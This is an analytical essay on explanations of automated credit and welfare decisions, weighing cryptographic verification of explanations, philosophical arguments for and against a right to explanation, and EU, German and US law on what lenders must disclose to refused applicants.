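The analogy with judges also exposes a danger. If the reasons given for a decision can be separate from how someone reached it, a lender could refuse a person on bad grounds and then write down good ones. A judge could do this too, but a higher court can overturn a ruling whose stated reasons don't hold up. Górski suggests that a language model could write the justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules, and acknowledges that such models sometimes invent facts. They can also give convincing reasons that had no influence on the decision. If the loan applicant received only a well-written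 justification, she might never learn that the late payment had counted against her.

Kolářová and Schmude (2026), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, avoid this problem by asking for both a justification and an explanation. They want organisations to disclose the goals and values behind a system, and they explicitly exclude text that merely rationalises an individual output. In the framework they adopt, the justification states what the organisation is trying to do, and the explanation records whether it did so. If an organisation claims that race plays no part in its decisions and a decision looks racially biased, the affected person should be able to trigger a review.

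The paper makes three claims for justifications. First, people see an automated system as carrying out the intentions of the institution behind it, so they want to know why a result is right as well as how it was produced. Second, reasons help people decide whether to accept a decision or contest it, and how to contest it. Third, organisations that have to disclose their reasons will think harder about them while building the system. This is a position paper with no experiment of its own, and the third claim in particular needs testing.

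Kolářová and Schmude also expect justifications to make unfavourable decisions easier to accept, which should make us cautious. They cite a project in which members of a community helped choose the priorities of a system for distributing donated food, and then accepted even decisions that favoured someone else. A refused borrower who only reads the lender's reasons has had no such say in the rules, and if she accepts the refusal, she may be giving up a valid complaint.

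Kolářová and Schmude try to prevent this by designing justifications that present more than one point of view and invite opposition. Their example is a system that the Austrian employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' employability, until the authorities halted it in 2020. One sample sheet gives arguments on both sides of whether a wrong classification could harm people. Another lists the agency's stated ethical principles for the system, but it is much weaker, since any organisation can write down good principles. Kolářová and Schmude suggest adding a sheet on whether the agency kept to them.

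They also warn against making affected people responsible for policing the system, and compare this to cookie banners, which most people click away. Institutions should establish that a system is legitimate before anyone has to complain about it.

According to Huang and Grote, a model has to be reliable and has to predict the right thing. Developers often can't measure what they care about, so they use a measurable substitute that may not match it. For example, spending on a patient's health care is a poor measure of how much care the patient needs, and a school's past results are a poor guide to one student's grade. Experts have to check for this problem, but Huang and Grote want the public to be assured that the evidence supporting a model exists and meets proper standards, for instance through a short document on the model's performance and design.

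### Checking an explanation without trusting its author

The loan applicant gets her explanation from the organisation she suspects of a mistake. The simplest safeguard is for the lender to store her inputs, the version of the formula and the score when it makes the decision. An ombudsman can later run the formula again and check whether it gives 38. To show that nobody has altered the record since, the lender can compute a short digital fingerprint of it and deposit that with an outsider. Changing a single digit of the record would produce a different fingerprint. But the fingerprint would not reveal the false late payment, because that was in the record from the start.

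The ombudsman needs the formula to repeat the calculation, but the lender may not want to hand it over. The lender can instead publish a cryptographic commitment to the formula. Nobody can read the formula from the commitment, and the lender cannot later produce a different formula that matches it. The lender mixes in a long random number, because otherwise an outsider could try plausible formulas until one matched. However, the commitment doesn't show that the lender used the formula for any particular applicant.

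A zero-knowledge proof can fill that gap. It convinces someone that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data. Both sides know a public input x and a checking procedure P, and the prover shows that it knows a secret w for which

P(x, w) = 1.

For the loan, x would include the applicant's record, the decision, the explanation and the commitment, while w would be the formula. A lender that follows the rules can always produce a valid proof, and one that cheats has only a negligible chance of doing so.

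Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, built such a system for LIME, in response to the argument by Bordt and colleagues that post hoc explanations fail when the parties' interests conflict. It works as follows:

1. The bank commits to its model and to a secret random number.
2. The customer submits an input and a random number of her own.
3. The two numbers together determine which altered copies of her record LIME will use, so neither side can pick convenient ones.
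4. The bank computes the decision and the explanation, and generates a proof that it used those copies, ran each of them through the committed model, and fitted LIME's simple model correctly.
5. The customer's software checks the proof.

Checking a solution is often easier than finding it, and ExpProof exploits this in the fourth step. LIME looks for the weights w that minimise a loss ℓ(w). Instead of proving every step of that search, the bank supplies a number g that is provably no higher than the lowest possible loss. If

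ℓ(w) − g ≤ ε,

then no other weights could improve on the bank's explanation by more than ε.

Yadav and colleagues also tested BorderLIME, which starts from a point near the applicant where the decision changes. This helps when everyone similar to the applicant gets the same decision, because ordinary LIME then has little variation to explain.

Esposito, Bruschi and Sciuto (2026), in *Cognitive oracles*, proved that a different type of explanation was computed correctly. Their software compares satellite images to decide whether a landowner has maintained enough vegetation to earn carbon credits. A landowner who disagrees can appeal to a jury, which can ask for a map of the parts of the image that influenced the result. The company running the model must then prove that it computed the map correctly.

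| Proof | Time to generate | Time to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LIME explanation (Yadav and colleagues) | 1.17 minutes | 0.11 seconds |
| BorderLIME explanation (Yadav and colleagues) | 4.85 minutes | 0.30 seconds |
| One image comparison (Esposito and colleagues) | 57 seconds to 32 minutes | 0.04 to 0.48 seconds |
| Explanation of an image comparison (Esposito and colleagues) | about 2 hours 16 minutes | about half a second |

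The times in the last two rows were measured on a laptop and those in the first two on a server with 64 processors, so they are not directly comparable. All the models were small. The neural networks in ExpProof had two layers of 16 units, and its random forests had five or six trees, compared with 500 in Rotterdam's welfare model. Still, a lender could reasonably spend a minute or two on a disputed refusal, and the applicant could check the result almost instantly.

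Esposito and colleagues come closer than ExpProof to accountability in Bovens's sense, because their design includes a forum that can demand an explanation and overturn the decision. However, they built only the proofs and the software that checks them, and the voting is still only a concept.

### What a valid proof leaves open

ExpProof prevents a bank from making decisions with one model and explaining them with another. But the bank could still train a single model that discriminates and yields harmless-looking explanations, and Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that their proof would not reveal this. The bank can also choose LIME's settings before committing to them. One setting, the width of the neighbourhood, changes how much the applicant's debt appears to matter, and the explanation could come with a valid proof whichever settings the bank chose.

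A proof doesn't show that the applicant's record is true either, but it could help her find the mistake. She can only check a proof against an input she knows, so if the lender has added data from a credit bureau, it must show her those data too, and she would then see the late payment. The lender could also prove that the committed formula gives 58 points for the same record without the late payment. This what-if proof needs to cover only one run of the model, whereas the LIME proofs in ExpProof covered 300 altered copies of the input. It also avoids LIME's approximations.

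*Verified SHAP* (2026) computes exact Shapley values for neural networks, or bounds that provably contain them, whereas existing software often estimates them. This could show whether a lender calculated the values correctly, but not which comparison it should have used, since both SHAP explanations of the loan refusal were already exact.

*ZKBoost* (2026) proves that a model came from a stated training procedure and a committed dataset without revealing either the model or the data, but someone still has to vouch for the dataset. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) also proves claims about a model relative to committed training data, and explicitly excludes attacks in which the provider chooses or forges those data.

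In *ZK-SR117*, Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) wanted a bank to be able to prove to American regulators how much its approval rates differ between white and nonwhite mortgage applicants, without disclosing its model or its customers' records. They tested their system on real applications from 2022, using a simple model with four inputs. It proved the gap for 32,768 applications in 32 batches, each in under four seconds, and the result was within 0.0029 of the true value. But a placeholder code in the data had at first distorted the fairness figure, and if they hadn't corrected it, the system could have produced a valid proof of a meaningless number.

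The regulator is supposed to supply a random number that determines which applications the bank must use, but a dishonest bank could still remove awkward applications from the pool beforehand. To prevent this, Uddin and colleagues propose that the bank commit to the whole pool first, though they have not yet built this part of their design.

Banks could avoid most of the mathematics by running the calculation on a protected chip that certifies which program it ran. Uddin and colleagues concede that this is faster and simpler today. But the regulator would have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have broken such protections before.

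An outside auditor can investigate things that no proof covers. She can ask why the lender penalises late payments only above a certain debt, trace entries back to the creditors who reported them, and question staff. Some legal scholars reviewed in Nannini's *Habemus a Right to an Explanation* therefore favour layered transparency, in which affected people get meaningful information about decisions while regulators and independent experts examine the system in depth.

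The value of an audit depends on the auditor, though. Uddin and colleagues say that arguably the main way oversight of bank models fails in practice is that nominally independent reviewers approve models without real scrutiny. Cryptography can prove who signed a review and when, but not that the reviewer thought about it. Cryptography is more helpful when the audit is good. If the auditor examines the model behind a published commitment, an applicant can check that the same model decided her case, which she can't do with an ordinary audit report.

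### The argument for a right to explanation

So far, the lender has explained itself only if it wished to or if some forum could compel it. Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, argues that people have a moral right to explanations, whether or not the law recognises it. Her argument has five premises:

1. People have a right when a limit on what decision-makers may do is necessary to protect an important and widespread interest from a standing threat, at a tolerable cost.
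2. People have such an interest in informed self-advocacy, which means being able to present their interests and values to decision-makers and to adapt their behaviour to the rules. This matters morally in institutions that are hierarchical and that people have not freely chosen to be part of.
3. Opaque decisions seriously threaten informed self-advocacy.
4. Explanations of the rules, covering both how they produce decisions and what justifies them, are necessary to protect it.
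5. The cost of providing these explanations is tolerable.

If all five are true, decision-makers owe people explanations. The loan applicant's case shows why the third premise is plausible. She can't tell the lender that it has confused her with someone else, because she doesn't know that it has, and she can't plan around a rule she has never seen. Lending less obviously meets the second premise, since a borrower can try another lender. But it is hard to live in Germany without a credit check, so a false entry on file may cause the same problem at the next bank.

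Vredenburgh's right to explanation would cover the rule and its justification, which is more than a list of SHAP values provides. But knowing the rule might not be enough for the applicant to correct the mistake. She would also need to see the record the lender applied it to.

### Objections to the right

Several critics think a right to explanation would hold automated decisions to a standard that nobody applies to human decisions. Huang and Grote attribute a version of this objection to Zerilli and colleagues (2019). A human loan officer cannot describe what happened in her brain, and her stated reasons may not be her real ones. Service companies, public authorities and even scientists routinely disclose less than advocates demand of algorithms. A double standard could also make institutions worse, for example if an organisation kept an inaccurate human procedure because it didn't have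 to explain how people decided.

This is a strong objection to demanding a full account of a model's inner workings, but Vredenburgh does not demand one. According to Kolářová and Schmude, she has pointed out that people rarely care about the exact thought process behind a human decision and want to know whether someone can defend it. The double standard would also disappear if human decision-makers had to give reasons. Jongepier and Keymolen, as summarised by Nannini, argue that what matters is whether a decision is justified, whoever or whatever made it. A manager can at least question a human loan officer, which is harder to do with a formula nobody is allowed to see.

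Grote and Paulo (2025) doubt that explanations would protect people even if they received them. As Huang and Grote describe the argument, interpreting an explanation of an algorithm correctly takes both statistical training and knowledge of the subject, which laypeople can't be expected to have. Independent testing of whether a system is safe and reliable would serve people better. We already rely on science this way, trusting institutions to make sure competent experts have checked the results.

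Experiments partly support Grote and Paulo, since laypeople often misread SHAP explanations of credit decisions, though a chatbot's corrections helped. But the loan applicant needs no statistics to understand that her file contains someone else's late payment. Independent testing wouldn't have helped her either, because the formula could pass every reliability test while the lender applied it to the wrong data. Huang and Grote make a partial reply along these lines, although Grote is one of the critics. They note that counterfactual explanations are easy to produce and that even children learn to reason about what would have happened otherwise. But they also find that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to detect wrong data, so their reply doesn't justify relying on the form of explanation that lenders find easiest to give.

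Taylor (2023) argues in *Explanation and The Right to Explanation* that the moral reasons for wanting explanations call for something that is difficult, perhaps impossible, to extract from an automated system. According to Huang and Grote, she holds that the available explanations may miss the context of a decision or fail to identify what made the difference. She recommends evaluating automated decisions by their outcomes instead. For example, a lender could give every applicant a flawless explanation while its formula denied credit to most young adults. Comparing approval rates across age groups would reveal this pattern, which the individual letters would not show.

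For patterns like that, looking at outcomes is the better method, and the proofs by Uddin and colleagues show that a bank could allow such a check without opening its files. But a handful of people with a stranger's late payment on file would barely change an approval rate, so they would go on being refused loans even though the lender's overall results looked excellent. A simple model such as the loan formula also lets us identify exactly what made the difference. Taylor's doubts about extracting explanations apply mainly to complex models, and might be a reason to avoid such models when the stakes are high.

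In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg reject a right to an explanation in most cases and for most kinds of explanation. They consider several versions of the right, including a right to an explanation of a specific bureaucratic decision and a right based on public reason, the idea that those who govern must give reasons that citizens can share. Huang and Grote count them among the critics who fear a double standard between automated and traditional decisions.

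A general right to an explanation can be worthwhile even if only a few people ever need one to correct a mistake. Most people will never stand trial, but everyone has a right to a fair one, partly because nobody knows in advance who will need it. Similarly, a refused applicant can't tell whether her file is wrong until someone shows it to her. The rarity of such cases does count against expensive explanations for trivial decisions. Munch, Bjerring and Mainz (2024) would limit the right to high-stakes decisions, which would include most refusals of credit and benefits but not the choice of an advertisement.

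Other philosophers accept that explanations matter but doubt that informed self-advocacy is enough to justify a right to them. Seth Lazar's argument, which appears in MINT Research's *Legitimacy, Authority, Democracy, Explanation*, starts from the idea that people must be able to know about and challenge the power that governs them. Opaque systems may make that impossible. This argument is most convincing for public authorities, and for private companies to the extent that they govern people's lives.

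Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, look instead at how decision-makers ought to treat the people they decide about. They argue that decision-makers have duties of consideration, which concern both what they believe about someone and how they act on those beliefs. They also argue that using an automated system sometimes violates these duties. On this view, a lender might wrong the loan applicant by relying on a late payment that it never checked against her date of birth, even if she never asked for an explanation.

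## What the law requires decision-makers to explain

In the European Union, the main rules on explaining automated decisions are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 15 entitles people to ask an organisation what data it holds about them and to get a copy. If the organisation also makes automated decisions about them, Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the significance and expected consequences of the processing.

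For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this requirement covers explanations of individual decisions. The lender could tell the loan applicant that it scores people on income, debt and payment history, which describes the logic but is the same for everyone. Or it could tell her that a late payment on her file lowered her score by 20 points.

### The dispute over individual decisions

In 2016, Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that the GDPR would in effect create a right to an explanation of decisions already made. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi soon replied that no such right existed. They pointed out that "envisaged consequences" refers to the future, so an organisation could supply the required information before making any decision. The GDPR mentions an explanation "of the decision reached" only in Recital 71, and recitals help courts interpret a law but are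 not binding. Article 22(3), which is binding, lists the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. It does not list a right to an explanation, although the European Parliament had wanted to include one.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in 2017 that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for instance to contest a decision. They also doubted that one can separate a system's general logic from its individual results. The loan formula supports this doubt, because anyone who has the formula and the applicant's record can work out that she scored 38 and why. But a vague description of the logic, such as "we consider your payment history", would not let her do this, so the disagreement still mattered in practice.

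### Who has to explain a credit score

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) first had to settle who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another relies on it. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, a lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the individual factors and their weights, which it called trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

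The German court that referred the case saw that the applicant could be left without an explanation if only the bank counted as making a decision. SCHUFA would then not owe her any information about the logic behind the score. The bank would owe her that information but could not provide it, because SCHUFA had never told the bank how it calculated the score.

The CJEU closed this gap by reading "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score. It relied on the referring court's finding that a bank almost always refuses a loan when the score is too low. Calculating a score therefore counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract.

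The ruling left open how an applicant could show that a bank had drawn strongly on her score. In June 2025, OLG Nürnberg (2025), a German appeal court, put the burden of proof on the person affected. It did not require the credit bureau to help establish the facts, because the bureau can't see how its customers reach their decisions either. An applicant with a right to an explanation from SCHUFA could therefore lose because only her bank had the evidence she needed.

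### What the explanation has to contain

In the next case, a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Yet *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), a post on a consumer law blog, reports that her credit score was good.

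According to the CJEU's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the agency told CK only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". In 2019 an Austrian court found that this did not explain the score. The decision became final, but the agency provided nothing further, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the decision, concluded that the agency had already done enough. CK then went to court again.

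The Viennese court now had to work out exactly what to order. It appointed an expert, who thought CK should get at least four things:

- the personal data that the agency had used;
- the mathematical formula;
- the value assigned to her for each factor;
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information. The court thought she could not verify it with anything less.

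The CJEU ruled in February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated process worked and what result it produced. This largely decided the old dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. The Court reasoned that people need to understand a decision to contest it, but it did not adopt the expert's list. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand it. In its press release, the Court summarised the duty as describing the "procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data the organisation used, and how.

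"Actually applied" means that an explanation must be faithful to the model that made the decision. An explanation of the harmless model in the experiment by Slack and colleagues would plainly fail this requirement, since a different model made the real decisions. A LIME explanation of the real model is harder to judge because it is only approximate. If a bank argued that a layperson can understand only an approximation, it would still have to show that the approximation was close enough in her case, and a plausible list of inputs wouldn't be enough to show this.

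The Court also said it could be appropriate to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, or the answer to a what-if query. The Court only suggested it, and didn't specify which data the organisation should vary. A bank could follow the suggestion by telling the loan applicant that she would have got the loan if her debt had been €10,000. But she must also be able to understand which of her data the bank used, so the bank would still have to mention the late payment, whichever comparison it chose. This is an improvement over a SHAP explanation that reports only the main reason.

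The loan applicant still has CK's problem with verification. She can check whether the listed income, debt and late payment are hers, but she can't tell from a plain-language summary whether the bank has described their effects correctly. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and Huber concluded in a 2026 review that technical research matches these legal duties poorly. For example, the properties that Sovrano and colleagues scored for the AI Act concern how well a method describes a model, whereas the loan applicant first needs to know whether the model received the right data.

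### What trade secrets protect

Dun & Bradstreet had argued that a trade secret excused it from saying more. Austrian law supported this argument: according to datenschutz notizen, a data protection blog, one provision generally denied people access if it would endanger a company's business or trade secrets. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide in advance that secrecy always prevails over access, because the outcome depends on the interests in each case.

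The Court instead required an organisation that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret, or another person's data, to give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the affected person may see. This is consistent with Recital 63 of the GDPR, which protects trade secrets but does not accept them as a reason to withhold everything.

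Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known or easily accessible to people in the field, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The lender's formula might well qualify. The late payment on the applicant's file would not, because it has no commercial value as a secret and another company reported it. Telling her that the lender would have approved her without the late payment reveals one result of the formula, far less than a competitor would need to copy it.

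The procedure works less well for the loan applicant if she has to challenge the formula itself, because she cannot tell the authority what to look for in a document she has not seen. The lender, meanwhile, can explain its side in detail. The EU directive on trade secrets offers one way to reduce this disadvantage. In lawsuits over stolen secrets, it lets a court restrict access to a few people, who must include at least one individual from each party and the parties' lawyers. A court could use a similar arrangement for explanations and let the applicant's lawyer or an expert examine the formula in confidence. That would be expensive for one refused loan, so it makes more sense in a test case that many applicants can later rely on.

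German courts used to protect scoring methods much more strongly. In conference slides, Blasek (2025) summarises a 2014 Federal Court of Justice ruling under the law that preceded the GDPR. The court treated the formula, the general quantities in the calculation, the weights and the choice of comparison groups as secrets that outweighed people's interest in transparency. In April 2025, by contrast, a regional court held that people are entitled to an understandable explanation of which data affect their score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrets did not justify withholding it (LG Bayreuth, 2025).

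### The German judgments of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, the Federal Court of Justice decided four cases against SCHUFA. In *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, the lawyer Clemens Pfitzer (2026) describes the leading case, in which a man had received a letter from SCHUFA in October 2023. According to Pfitzer, the letter listed the scores that SCHUFA had sent to companies over the previous twelve months, with ratings for each type of data. For requests by the same bank, the stated probability that he would meet his obligations ranged from 2.13 to 22.43 percent, and the letter did not explain why it varied.

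The letter also gave a general "base score" of 20.22 percent. Rijo (2026) reports in *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* that SCHUFA sorted its information into types such as past payment defaults, recent credit activity, amount of credit used and length of credit history. The two sides disagreed about how much each type contributed to the scores.

An appeal court in Dresden had ordered SCHUFA to disclose the weights of the criteria that affected the score most, and to explain how informative the score was. It did not think anyone had to be harmed before SCHUFA owed them this information. The Federal Court of Justice set aside the Dresden judgments where they went against SCHUFA and sent the cases back. SCHUFA won all four appeals, but the Federal Court's reasons help consumers more than the outcome suggests.

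SCHUFA won mainly because the Dresden court had not checked whether the scores affected the claimants. The Federal Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of a score only if a third party relied heavily on it to decide about a contract. This may leave the base score unexplained. SCHUFA says it calculates that score only to inform the consumer and doesn't send it to companies, and the Dresden court now has to determine whether this is true.

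But the court made it much easier to prove that a score mattered. The claimant has to show that SCHUFA sent a score to a company and that the company, or one connected to it, made an unfavourable decision about a contract at around that time. The court will then presume that the score was decisive unless SCHUFA casts doubt on that. A letter from SCHUFA listing the scores it has sent and the dates it sent them, together with the company's refusal letter, could therefore be enough to make the case.

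Pfitzer names six appeal courts, including Nuremberg's, whose stricter standards the judgment rejects. It rejects them because rights under EU law have to be enforceable, and this one would be of little use if the claimant had to prove what happened inside a bank. SCHUFA argued, with good reason, that it cannot see inside the bank either. But SCHUFA does business with the bank and can ask it what happened, whereas the bank has little reason to help a customer it has turned away. If the bank tries to rebut the presumption by giving another reason for the refusal, the claimant at least learns that reason.

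Once the presumption applies, SCHUFA must explain the criteria behind its ratings of types of data and how it weighs those types against each other. A table that rates them from "++" to "–" is not enough. SCHUFA must also address anything obviously puzzling, such as widely differing scores. The man in the leading case could therefore choose the contrast he wants explained, for example by asking what changed between a score of 2.13 percent and one of 22.43 percent.

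The court did not accept SCHUFA's general claim that such an explanation would reveal a protected algorithm. It followed the CJEU in requiring a court or authority to weigh the interests involved, but agreed that SCHUFA does not have to provide a complex formula or explain every step. The GDPR also does not entitle people to information about the scoring model's scientific reliability. The loan applicant could therefore learn how much a late payment counted against her, but not whether people with a late payment and a debt above €10,000 default more often.

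Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, welcomes the presumption but objects that people can look into the calculation only after they have suffered a loss. She thinks citizens should be able to question systems that govern their lives before those systems exclude them from anything. One consumer quoted by vzbv, who had more than €300,000 in readily available funds, complained about the new SCHUFA score. Under the judgments, a person in that position could use Article 15(1)(h) to demand an explanation only if a company had turned them down or treated them badly based on the score.

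Hubrig's criticism applies most strongly to people who think a criterion or its weight is unfair. Someone with a false entry on file is better protected, because people have a right to a copy of their data even if no automated decision has been made. The loan applicant could have asked for a copy a year before she needed a loan, found the late payment and had it corrected. But few people do this when they have no reason to expect a problem, and a copy would not have told her how much the entry mattered.

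The judgments concern SCHUFA's old scores, and Bergmann (2026), in *SCHUFA-Score*, reports that the old method is due to disappear by the end of 2028. But the reasoning in the judgments applies to the GDPR in general, so it also covers other credit bureaus and newer methods. Section 37a of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act, a new provision on scoring, took effect on 20 November 2026. Lawmakers wrote it in response to the 2023 SCHUFA ruling. In February, the industry association Bitkom (2026) supported that aim but complained that the draft still failed to provide legal certainty, and objected in particular to an absolute ban on using address data.

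### Consumer credit and the AI Act

The GDPR provision leaves a large gap because it applies only to decisions that are solely automated. A bank can argue that it owes no explanation of the logic because an employee made the final decision. Two newer EU laws cover some of these cases.

The revised Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026. A directive takes effect through national laws, which member states were supposed to adopt by 20 November 2025. Germany was late. The Bundestag committee report on the German bill, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz* (2026), came out only in April 2026.

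Under Article 18(8), a consumer can request human intervention whenever automated processing of personal data helped assess her creditworthiness. Human intervention includes a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The lender must also let her state her view and ask for a review. The article applies even if an employee had real discretion.

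The duty to explain risks is unusual, and it could help the loan applicant. One risk of automated processing is that software adds an entry to the file of someone else with the same name. A bank that mentioned this would prompt her to check her file. But a bank could also write one sentence about the limits of statistical prediction and claim to have complied. Górski would also expect the bank to justify its assessment. Courts have yet to settle how far the duty goes.

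Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of a high-risk AI system, such as one used for credit scoring, recruitment or decisions about public benefits. If the decision significantly affects someone and they consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. They have this right even if an employee was involved, provided the decision was based on the system's output.

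| | When it applies | What the person can ask for | Main limits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | A solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect | Which of her data the organisation used, and how this produced the result | Trade secrets and other people's data, weighed case by case |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Automated processing of personal data played a part in a credit assessment | The logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision | Excludes mortgages and most loans above €100,000 |
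| AI Act, Article 86 | A decision based on a listed high-risk AI system significantly affects her, and she considers it harmful | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Excludes critical infrastructure, allows exceptions in other laws, and gives way where EU law already provides the right |

The last limit means that Article 86 will probably add little for refused borrowers, who already have the other two rights. It matters more when an employee considers the system's output before a welfare agency selects someone for investigation or an employer rejects an applicant, because that person may have no right to an explanation under the GDPR.

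Article 86 also applies only to decisions involving an AI system. The Act excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. If a developer wrote the loan formula by hand, the applicant has no right under Article 86, even though she can't see that formula any more easily than one a program derived from past loans. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive don't make this distinction.

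In 2026 the EU postponed the main duties for high-risk systems of these kinds to December 2027. It is less clear whether it also postponed Article 86. The European Commission had proposed postponing Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which cover the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements they must meet and the duties of the organisations that build and use them. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so if the postponement covers only those three sections, the article has applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

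A bank could still reasonably argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to yet, because no system legally counts as high-risk until the classification rule in Section 1, Article 6, applies. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already exists and includes credit scoring. Both readings are possible, and the second would avoid leaving a right in force that nobody can use.

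Even if the applicant wins that argument, the bank may have little to tell her. The postponed sections also require developers to give organisations the information they need to interpret a system's output. A bank that bought its model could therefore owe an explanation more than a year before its supplier has to help it give one. Until a court settles this, a refused borrower would do better to rely on the GDPR and the consumer credit rules.

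### Reasons for refusal in the United States

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, long before anyone used machine learning to assess loans. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. It may not say only that she failed to reach the required score or to meet its internal standards.

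These duties apply whether a person, a formula or a neural network made the decision. The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. It doesn't require the lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and it advises against giving more than four reasons.

The commentary suggests that the lender look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average, either for people who just reached the passing score or for all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

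Suppose the applicants who narrowly passed resemble the approved applicant who scored 53 and had the same debt as the loan applicant but no late payment. The loan applicant does worse only on the late payment, so the late payment is the principal reason.

A SHAP explanation that compares her with the typical approved applicant, who scores 70, puts debt first. That comparison, which isn't one of the two in the commentary, gives a noticeably different result for her. By suggesting two comparisons, American law goes some way towards regulating the choice, but it leaves lenders some discretion. The two comparisons can disagree, and a lender still has to decide how to describe a penalty that depends on both a late payment and a high debt. Regulation B's sample form has separate phrases for delinquent credit obligations and for excessive obligations in relation to income.

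The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for these rules, applied them to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that lenders cannot use a model if its complexity prevents them from identifying the specific and accurate reasons for a refusal. It warned that post hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to check the approximation, which may be impossible for some models. This is close to Rudin's position, although the bureau did not require readable models.

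The second circular, in 2023, dealt with the sample form. A lender that relies on unusual data cannot tick the nearest printed reason if it doesn't match the actual reason. For example, if a lender cuts someone's credit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague. She would need to know what about her purchases counted against her.

The bureau withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The Act, Regulation B and the official commentary did not change, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons. But lenders no longer have a clear public statement of how this requirement applies to machine learning, and a lender with a hard-to-explain model may now think the bureau is less likely to object. Applicants can still sue, although someone given a plausible but inaccurate reason will rarely know she has grounds to.

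A separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, is just as important for the loan applicant. If a lender refuses a loan based even partly on a credit bureau's report, it must name the bureau and tell the applicant that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute any errors in it. The notice doesn't identify errors, so she has to check the report for them herself.

These federal rules mostly concern credit, insurance and employment. In 2024 Colorado passed a broader act on AI systems that also covered decisions about matters such as housing, education and health care. The legislature postponed it before it took effect, and a later law on the subject, SB 26-189, is due to take effect in January 2027. Under the 2024 act, an organisation that made an unfavourable decision would have had to state the principal reasons, the system's contribution, and the type and source of the data the system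 processed. It would also have had to let the person correct wrong data and appeal. The source of the data would have been especially useful to the loan applicant, who has to find out which creditor reported the late payment.

### What the bank would have to write

Suppose that the loan applicant's lender is a bank and makes the decision automatically, using its own formula and an entry supplied by a credit bureau. If she invoked the GDPR, an adequate answer might read:

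> We calculated a score from your income of €30,000, your debt of €12,000 and one late payment reported to us. Income raises the score and debt lowers it. A late payment lowers the score only if you owe more than €10,000. In that case, it lowers the score by the same amount as a €20,000 drop in income would. Without the late payment, we would have approved your application.

The last sentence follows the CJEU's suggestion and may not be compulsory. The rest explains which data the bank used and how, without giving the formula. The bank could also send her the formula and her calculation. The CJEU objected to complex formulas because people can't understand them, but this one is simple.

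The Consumer Credit Directive would add something about risks and about what the score did to her application:

> Your score was below our minimum, and we refuse all applications below it. Our system relies on entries from other companies and does not check whether they are about you. You can tell us if anything is wrong and ask an employee to review the assessment and our decision.

If the formula counts as an AI system and Article 86 applies, the answer could be much shorter:

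> An automated credit score determined our decision. The main elements were your level of debt and your payment history.

This is probably not a "clear and meaningful" explanation, but "main elements" is vague enough that the bank could try giving it. She would not learn from "payment history" that the bank has a late payment on record, and if she has always paid on time, she might assume that her history counted in her favour.

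An American bank would have to send a notice like this:

> We are unable to approve your application because of delinquent credit obligations and excessive obligations in relation to income. We obtained information about you from the credit bureau named below, which did not make this decision. You can request a free copy of your report within 60 days and dispute any inaccurate information.

The American notice gives much less information about the formula than the first letter does. It leaves out the cut-off for debt, the size of the penalty and the fact that neither problem alone would have led to a refusal. An applicant with a correct file who wanted to plan her next application would learn more from the European letters.

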